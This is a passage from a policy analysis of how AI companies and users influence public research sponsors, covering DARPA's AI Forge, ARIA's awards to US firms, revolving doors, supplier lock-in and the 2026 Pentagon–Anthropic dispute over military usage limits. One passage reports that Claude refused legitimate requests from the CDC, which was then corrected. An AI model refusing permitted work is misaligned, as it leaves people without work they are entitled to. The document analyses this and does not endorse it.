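DARPA's programme page tells frontier companies that AI Forge can strengthen their credibility in national security and let them help shape the infrastructure for verifying future AI systems. Under Stigler's theory, the second benefit deserves attention because companies that help design a verification method may later have to satisfy it.

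Consensus can also remove topics that companies dislike. If consensus required that nobody object, and each of the eight companies had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a topic, at least one company would object to 57% of topics. Competition between the companies would not protect a topic that all of them disliked, such as a test slow enough to delay every new model.

A research agenda can settle questions in advance. The first list, for example, included research on protecting systems that keep learning after release, and assumed that the military benefits of such systems outweigh their risks. A researcher who thought the armed forces should avoid these systems would have had little to propose under that heading. The assumption may not have come from the companies, since military users had their own reasons to want the systems. The revised list has no separate heading for the topic.

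The companies may also influence the choice of projects. In its June announcement, DARPA planned a forum of universities, companies and government bodies that would fund, guide and manage the research. It is unclear from GovSignals' description whether companies have seats on the Governing Council. If they do, they could help choose the people who study their own models.

DARPA also warned universities that it would share their replies to its June request with outside advisers, including company representatives once they joined the forum. Those replies described researchers and facilities, so a company could use them to find people to hire or work with. If scientists knew that a company might read their later proposals, they could also hesitate to suggest looking for a serious flaw in its model.

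AI Forge reserves its money for universities by excluding national laboratories, UARCs and FFRDCs, even though federal rules require FFRDCs to stay free of conflicts of interest. University researchers often need access to AI developers' models, and many of their students hope to work for those developers. One-year projects add to the pressure to stay on good terms with the developers, because a team that wants to continue may soon need the same access again.

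These features give companies opportunities to steer the programme, but they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture. Better evidence would be a record of which topics officials had in mind before the workshop, which disappeared afterwards, and who had objected. DARPA could publish this for each revision without revealing anything about a company's technology.

### ARIA's awards to US companies

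In the UK, a dispute over ARIA's awards to US companies raised a different concern. A 2026 investigation by the news site Democracy for Sale and the Guardian found that ARIA had awarded £52 million to US technology firms and venture capital projects. The money came from about £400 million that ARIA had allocated in two years, according to Amin and Wichers in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. Nine recipients were based in the US, and another three had US headquarters and had set up British arms shortly before receiving their awards.

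The largest award described was £10.9 million to Pillar VC, a US venture capital firm, for fellowships for AI researchers. Pillar had incorporated its British subsidiary the day before. Normal Computing, an AI company backed by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, received £6 million three weeks after setting up its British arm. Rain Neuromorphics, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, received almost £9 million to develop energy-efficient AI. Amin and Wichers could not find out whether Rain was still trading, and ARIA has closed one of the company's two contracts.

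ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams. That is consistent with the investigation's figures, since £52 million is about 13% of £400 million. ARIA also said that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific abilities to the UK, and that its contracts ensure the benefits return there. The two sides disagree about what the UK gets for the money.

Normal Computing replied that ARIA had required it to build a British operation, and that it had since spent about one and a half times the award in the UK. Motif Neurotech, which received £5 million for a wearable device to treat mental illness, said more than half was paying for work by a British start-up. These replies make the new subsidiaries look less suspicious, because a company that must open a British office before it can be paid will naturally open one just before the award. But the spending figures come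 from the companies themselves.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, questioned whether such awards served the purposes in the ARIA Act. This is a fair question about value for money, because ARIA does not normally take shares or intellectual property in the companies it funds. If one becomes very valuable, much of the gain could go to its American investors. Amin and Wichers understand that ARIA requires a royalty on intellectual property commercialised outside the UK, but they could not find out how this works in practice.

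None of this shows that ARIA was captured. Carpenter and Moss's tests require evidence that ARIA repeatedly passed over better proposals in favour of these companies, and that the companies acted to bring this about. The investigation reports no such evidence. Whether funding goes abroad doesn't show whether a programme was captured, because a British company could capture one through a friend inside the agency, and an American team could win every award on merit.

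The awards to investors raise a separate concern, whatever the investors' nationality. Pillar, a US venture firm, runs fellowships for AI researchers, and another, Fifty Years Industries, received £7 million to teach scientists to start companies. Both may meet promising researchers before other investors do. ARIA may be right that they are good at this work, but it should know whether they also invest in the people they train.

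### Job moves between sponsors and companies

Research agencies keep programme managers' terms short partly to stop them from forming lasting attachments to a field or a group of developers. But short terms also mean that more managers are looking for their next job, and AI companies are obvious employers for anyone who has run an AI programme. In an agency with 100 programme managers, about 33 leave each year if they each stay for three years, compared with about seven if they each stay for 15.

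There is evidence that the prospect of a job can change decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who went on to private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill.

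A programme manager's position is probably closer to the patent examiner's than to the lawyer's. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning a hard case against a company, but a programme manager hands out money and opportunities that companies want. Stopping a bad project also shows good judgement, but it is less visible than winning a case and may annoy people who will soon be hiring.

US law already bars officials from working on matters that would affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. It also permanently bars former officials from representing anyone to the government on specific matters they handled. But officials may still take the job, and these rules do little about a manager who avoids offending a whole industry before any negotiations begin.

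A longer ban on managers joining a funded company would be a stronger safeguard, but it would discourage recruits, who already give up a high salary. The agency could pay departing managers for a year while they wait. If 33 managers left each year and each received $250,000, the annual cost would be about $8 million. That may be reasonable for managers who control large AI programmes, but wasteful for those whose fields have no powerful companies.

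People who join a sponsor also bring ties with them. ITPro reported that James Wise, who chairs the UK's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, would remain a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. His experience is useful to a fund that invests in start-ups, and holding both posts is not evidence that he has favoured anyone. The fund could reassure competitors by publishing a list of the companies Balderton has an interest in and the decisions he stays out of.

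Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave sponsors short of people who understand the newest models. It could also become a way to punish particular companies, as some suspected when the White House removed the new head of the US testing centre days after he took the job. A sponsor can keep the expertise by letting people with industry experience advise on technical questions while others decide who gets funded.

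### Supplier lock-in

A company also gains influence when leaving becomes too expensive for its customer. If an agency has built 30 tools around one company's AI model, and adapting each tool to another model would cost $200,000, switching would cost $6 million. The company can therefore raise its price, as a long-established laboratory can.

Lock-in can also make the agency accept risks it would otherwise reject. If the model fails a safety test and the agency expects keeping it to cause $4 million of harm, keeping it will still be cheaper than replacing it. If replacement cost only $50,000 a tool, the total would be $1.5 million and the agency should replace the model. Officials who face the higher cost may also prefer not to order another test.

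Ministers say Arondite's model-switching software for the UK Ministry of Defence will reduce reliance on a small number of providers, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. The £3.1 million software could pay for itself quickly if the ministry uses many models.

However, the ministry might come to depend on Arondite instead. The Cabinet Office says the project extends Arondite's platform, Cobalt. The ministry could protect itself by securing the right to let another supplier maintain the connections between Cobalt and the ministry's systems. It should also try replacing a model before it needs to, because a switch it hasn't tested may be slow or expensive.

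Researchers can also become dependent on one developer. A team that develops an interpretability method on one company's model may have to rebuild much of it for another. AI Forge could reduce this risk by asking each team to repeat its main result on a second developer's model. If that added 15% to a $1.5 million project, it would cost $225,000. The sponsor would learn whether the method worked beyond the first model, and the team would have another model to work on if the first company withdrew access.

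### How well the safeguards work

Each of the three models gives AI companies a different main route to influence. The table compares them.

| Model | Main channel of developer influence | Usual safeguard | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated research agency | Helping to choose topics and supplying models | Short terms for programme managers | Many managers soon need another job |
| Contracted laboratory | Controlling access to models and data that the laboratory needs | Conflict-of-interest rules and a ban on competing with companies | The rules bind the laboratory, while the AI company can still refuse access |
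| Ordinary procurement | Knowing the true costs and becoming hard to replace | Competition for the contract | Competition weakens once the buyer depends on the winner |

A research agency that appoints programme managers for short terms can make them harder for companies to influence by overlapping those terms. If two managers know a programme and leave at different times, a company would have to influence both, and the second could question a decision that the first made just before joining industry. The overlap costs an extra salary, but it also preserves knowledge of the programme, as it did in Safeguarded AI.

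The conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs protect a company that shares its secrets, but they cannot make it share information it would rather withhold. Anthropic and the government each had something the other needed when they partnered on nuclear-weapons questions. A laboratory that brings only general AI expertise has much less to bargain with, so its sponsor should get a written agreement on access before paying for the work.

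The sponsor also needs to know when a laboratory has become too accommodating. In a statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the Pentagon announces new performance measures for its own laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs, beginning with a small pilot. It wants measures that auditors can check and that track results rather than activities. These could improve on reviews that rely mostly on the sponsor's own judgement. For AI safety, one useful measure would be how often a laboratory reported a serious fault that the developer had missed or disputed.

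Competition helps a buyer most if it continues after the first award. The Pentagon's prototype agreements with four frontier companies kept alternatives available at low cost. Competition lets a buyer compare suppliers' prices and abilities, but the suppliers can still share an interest in weak tests, so the buyer should get its safety requirements from people who do not sell the models.

All three models would benefit if funders published more about how they choose projects. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, but it publishes the names of the people and companies it funds, so journalists could add up the £52 million. Those records don't show why ARIA chose those companies. A short public note with each award could state who suggested the topic, who supplied the AI models, which staff had declared an interest and whether an outside reviewer had disagreed. Researchers could then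 compare hundreds of decisions and see whether they repeatedly favoured a company.

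## How do users gain influence over a sponsor, and what limits it?

Users can also influence a sponsor, because they know what they need and often control the budget that a finished tool will depend on. A sponsor that ignores them may fund something nobody adopts, but if it always does what they ask, it may neglect work that takes too long for them or mostly helps other people.

### How users pull research their way

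Suppose the official in charge of an agency's AI systems will stay for two years. A small improvement to the existing software would be ready after one year and save $4 million in each of the next nine. A new method of confining AI agents would cost the same to develop and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, it will save $60 million a year from the sixth year to the tenth. Over ten years, the improvement saves $36 million and the new method saves an expected $60 million. But during the official's two years, the improvement saves $4 million and the new method saves nothing.

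Users may also prefer a more capable AI system to a more restrained one. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, and a sponsor can afford only one of two $10 million projects.

| Project | Benefit to the agency | Benefit to claimants | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that handles more claims | $30m | –$5m | $25m |
| An agent that stops and asks when it is unsure | $5m | $40m | $45m |

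The agency would ask for the faster agent, although the cautious one does more good overall. Even caring managers could choose this way, because they see the harm from slow decisions every day but may never hear about a family that fell behind on the rent while an investigator looked into an honest claim.

A user rarely has to give orders to influence which projects a sponsor funds. A programme manager who needs an agency to sign a transition agreement can guess which projects the agency would sign for, and may never propose the others.

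A sponsor that shuts out users can end up funding research that nobody asked for, and may give more control to researchers, who have interests of their own, such as working on problems that lead to papers. Users also know things that researchers don't. For example, a nurse could warn researchers that staff will switch off a monitor that raises 20 false alarms a shift. GAO considered demand one of the two most important factors in whether DARPA's results got into use.

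### DARPA's pressure to be useful

ARPA, as DARPA was first called, began in 1958 with some protection from its users, the armed services. One argument for creating it was that rivalry among the services had let the Soviet Union reach space first. Azoulay and colleagues write that, after early criticism, the agency avoided hiring programme managers from the services. It could also carry unspent money into the next year, so managers had less reason to spend it on whatever was ready.

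In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Early research often can't pass such a test. A researcher studying how an AI model stores facts, for example, may be unable to name a military operation that the answer would help. The rule probably gave the armed services more influence over research sponsors, because a programme manager who needed a military function to point to would naturally ask them for one.

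DARPA's research then took on a stricter military mission, which lasted through Heilmeier's time as director. But the Vietnam War was also moving money from long-term research to military applications, so it is hard to say how much the amendment changed. DARPA returned to earlier-stage research between 1992 and 2000.

DARPA shifted again from 2001 under Tony Tether, who wanted it to bridge the gap between fundamental discovery and military use. Universities' share of its funding fell by half, even though total funding stayed constant. Tether favoured milestone reviews, which can end sound long-term projects even when the reviewers are fair. A sound four-year project with a 60% chance of passing each of three annual reviews has only a 22% chance of reaching its final year.

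Military users often helped to find a solution but rarely controlled it while DARPA was paying. Steve Welby, deputy director of one of DARPA's technical offices, argued at a 2004 workshop that the armed services concentrate on the near term because of their immediate needs, so DARPA should work on what commanders might want in the future. According to the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005), he said programme managers often thought that official military requirements limited innovation, and would stretch, ignore or bypass them.

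Welby was presenting his own agency to an audience that included defence companies, and he wasn't answering the universities' complaint. But if his account is right, Tether's shift was mainly DARPA's own choice, so it is weak evidence that users had captured the agency. The effect on a university team that lost its funding would have been much the same in either case.

### Close contact without control

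A 2010 study of DARPA by Erica Fuchs helps explain how a sponsor can work closely with users without obeying them. Programme managers talk to military liaison officers about what the armed forces need and to scientists about what might be possible, then bring together researchers who would not otherwise meet. Users supply the problems, but the manager chooses the researchers and can combine several users' requests into one broader problem.

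Fuchs relied partly on interviews with programme managers, who may overstate their independence. Another study cited by Azoulay and colleagues gives Fuchs's account some support from different evidence. It found that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were more likely to form new collaborations with funding from DARPA than from other agencies.

DARPA's programme for an unmanned combat aircraft shows how a user's control can grow as a project matures. From 1994 to 1998 the programme manager discussed the idea with military users, possible contractors and government laboratories. The Air Force became a partner, and by 2000 the Navy had joined and added requirements for landing on an aircraft carrier. In 2003 the work moved to a joint office. DARPA still ran it but coordinated much more closely with the services, and the design changed to meet their requirements. Welby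 said DARPA considered the programme highly successful, though the aircraft had not yet entered service.

The economist David Mowery has argued that DARPA succeeded partly because the armed forces were its single customer. Azoulay and colleagues think a clear mission matters more, because the military now buys only a small fraction of some technologies it needs, such as computers. AI companies also have many customers besides the military, so the Pentagon cannot assume they will build models on its terms.

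### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's terms for military customers. The Pentagon was both a sponsor and a user, because it was paying Anthropic to develop prototypes and its own staff used Claude. The terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

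In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

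Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

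On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

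Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
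| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not first given the company a fair chance to respond. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that its measures went far beyond that.

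The appeals court gave more weight to the needs of the armed forces from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling depended on what Anthropic could do before delivery. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it under the 2018 law, regardless of the supplier's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical system might not work as expected. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views.

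Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that Congress meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Both rulings remain in force. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the California court's order still blocks the broader designation, while the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished preparing to move its classified work to other models.

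On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

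### Who should set the limits?

The case against letting suppliers limit military action is strong. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or change an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters cannot remove the head of a company as they can a president, and a company may change its terms when it changes owners. Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions, which would involve the company in military decisions.

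But the defence department is only one part of an elected government. An "any lawful use" term restricts use only as far as existing law does, and Amodei complained that the law had fallen behind. Congress could settle this by writing the limits into law. Until it does, a company can decline to sell for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and the government can buy from another supplier.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says companies should help inform decisions about them, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted those limits, it may have objected more to who would interpret Anthropic's terms than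 to what they banned.

Independent testers could settle part of the argument by measuring how often a model picks the wrong target, and a contract could set a maximum error rate. Legislators and courts have to decide whether a government should watch its own citizens on a large scale, because no test can answer that question.

The dispute shows that a sponsor that is also the main user may treat a safeguard as an obstacle. In his January memorandum, Hegseth put the "any lawful use" instruction under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism". A researcher who depends on the Pentagon's money might hesitate to propose a safeguard that limits what its commanders can do. But the dispute was about terms of use, so it doesn't show that military users took control of a research programme. The Pentagon still supports research on controlling AI, through AI Forge.

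The dispute also affected sponsors and users who had no part in it. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The NNSA, Anthropic's partner on nuclear-weapons questions, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. A research team can therefore lose access to its AI model over the supplier's dispute with someone else.

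### Whose safety?

Defence and intelligence agencies want AI systems that withstand attack, keep secrets and obey authorised users. Their AI officers attended the workshop that shaped AI Forge's first research agenda. Much of the resulting work could also help civilians. Hospitals, for example, need AI agents that ignore malicious instructions.

Civilian users would also ask for other things. A hospital might want a system that tells a doctor when it is unsure about a dose. Someone refused a benefit would want an explanation they could challenge. People who are watched or accused through an AI system may need protection from its authorised user, so a model that obeys that user perfectly would not make them safer.

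The same behaviour can also protect one group and obstruct another. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to make it suitable for the agency's work. Refusals that keep people from learning how to spread a disease can also hinder scientists working to stop it. Public health agencies therefore have good reason to ask for research on how a model can distinguish these scientists from people who might cause harm.

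Most civilian users have little influence on research, because they cannot pay for it or spare staff for workshops. A sponsor could reserve a few projects for problems chosen by hospitals, local councils and groups that represent the public. Reserving two projects at its first-round minimum would cost AI Forge $3 million, or 7.5% of the $40 million listed for the programme.

### What protects a sponsor from its users

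The three models give users different ways to pressure the sponsor. Each also protects the sponsor from that pressure in its own way, and this protection can make adoption harder.

| Model | How users exert pressure | What shields the sponsor | What the shield can cost in adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated research agency | They can refuse to adopt the result | A separate budget and, for ARIA, legal independence from ministers | Users may have set aside no money or staff for the result |
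| Contracted laboratory | The sponsor is often the main user and decides whether to renew the agreement | Several customers, and some freedom for scientists to propose work | A tool built for several customers may suit none of them well |
| Ordinary procurement | They write the requirement and control the payment | Open topics, or several buyers with different needs | The best proposal may have no user ready to buy it |

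Protecting a programme from users' influence does not always reduce adoption, as the Air Force's Open competitions showed. A separate budget also protects a programme less than it seems to if the agency's leaders judge the programme mainly by how many users adopt its results.

Suppose an independent sponsor chooses tools that would each be worth $100 million in use, but users adopt only 15% of them. A second sponsor lets users choose tools, which would each be worth $30 million in use, and users adopt 60% of them. The expected value per tool is $15 million for the first sponsor and $18 million for the second.

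The independent sponsor could still choose the problem alone, then bring in a user after the first successful test. If the user's changes cut the tool's value to $80 million but doubled the adoption rate to 30%, the expected value would rise to $24 million. But if they cut the value below $60 million, the sponsor would have done better to let users choose from the start.

Users of a safety tool may most want to change the feature that protects other people. The benefits agency might accept the cautious agent only if its managers could switch off the caution whenever there was a backlog of claims. The sponsor should decide which features it will not give up before it starts looking for a user, because once it has started, it will badly want the agency to accept the tool.
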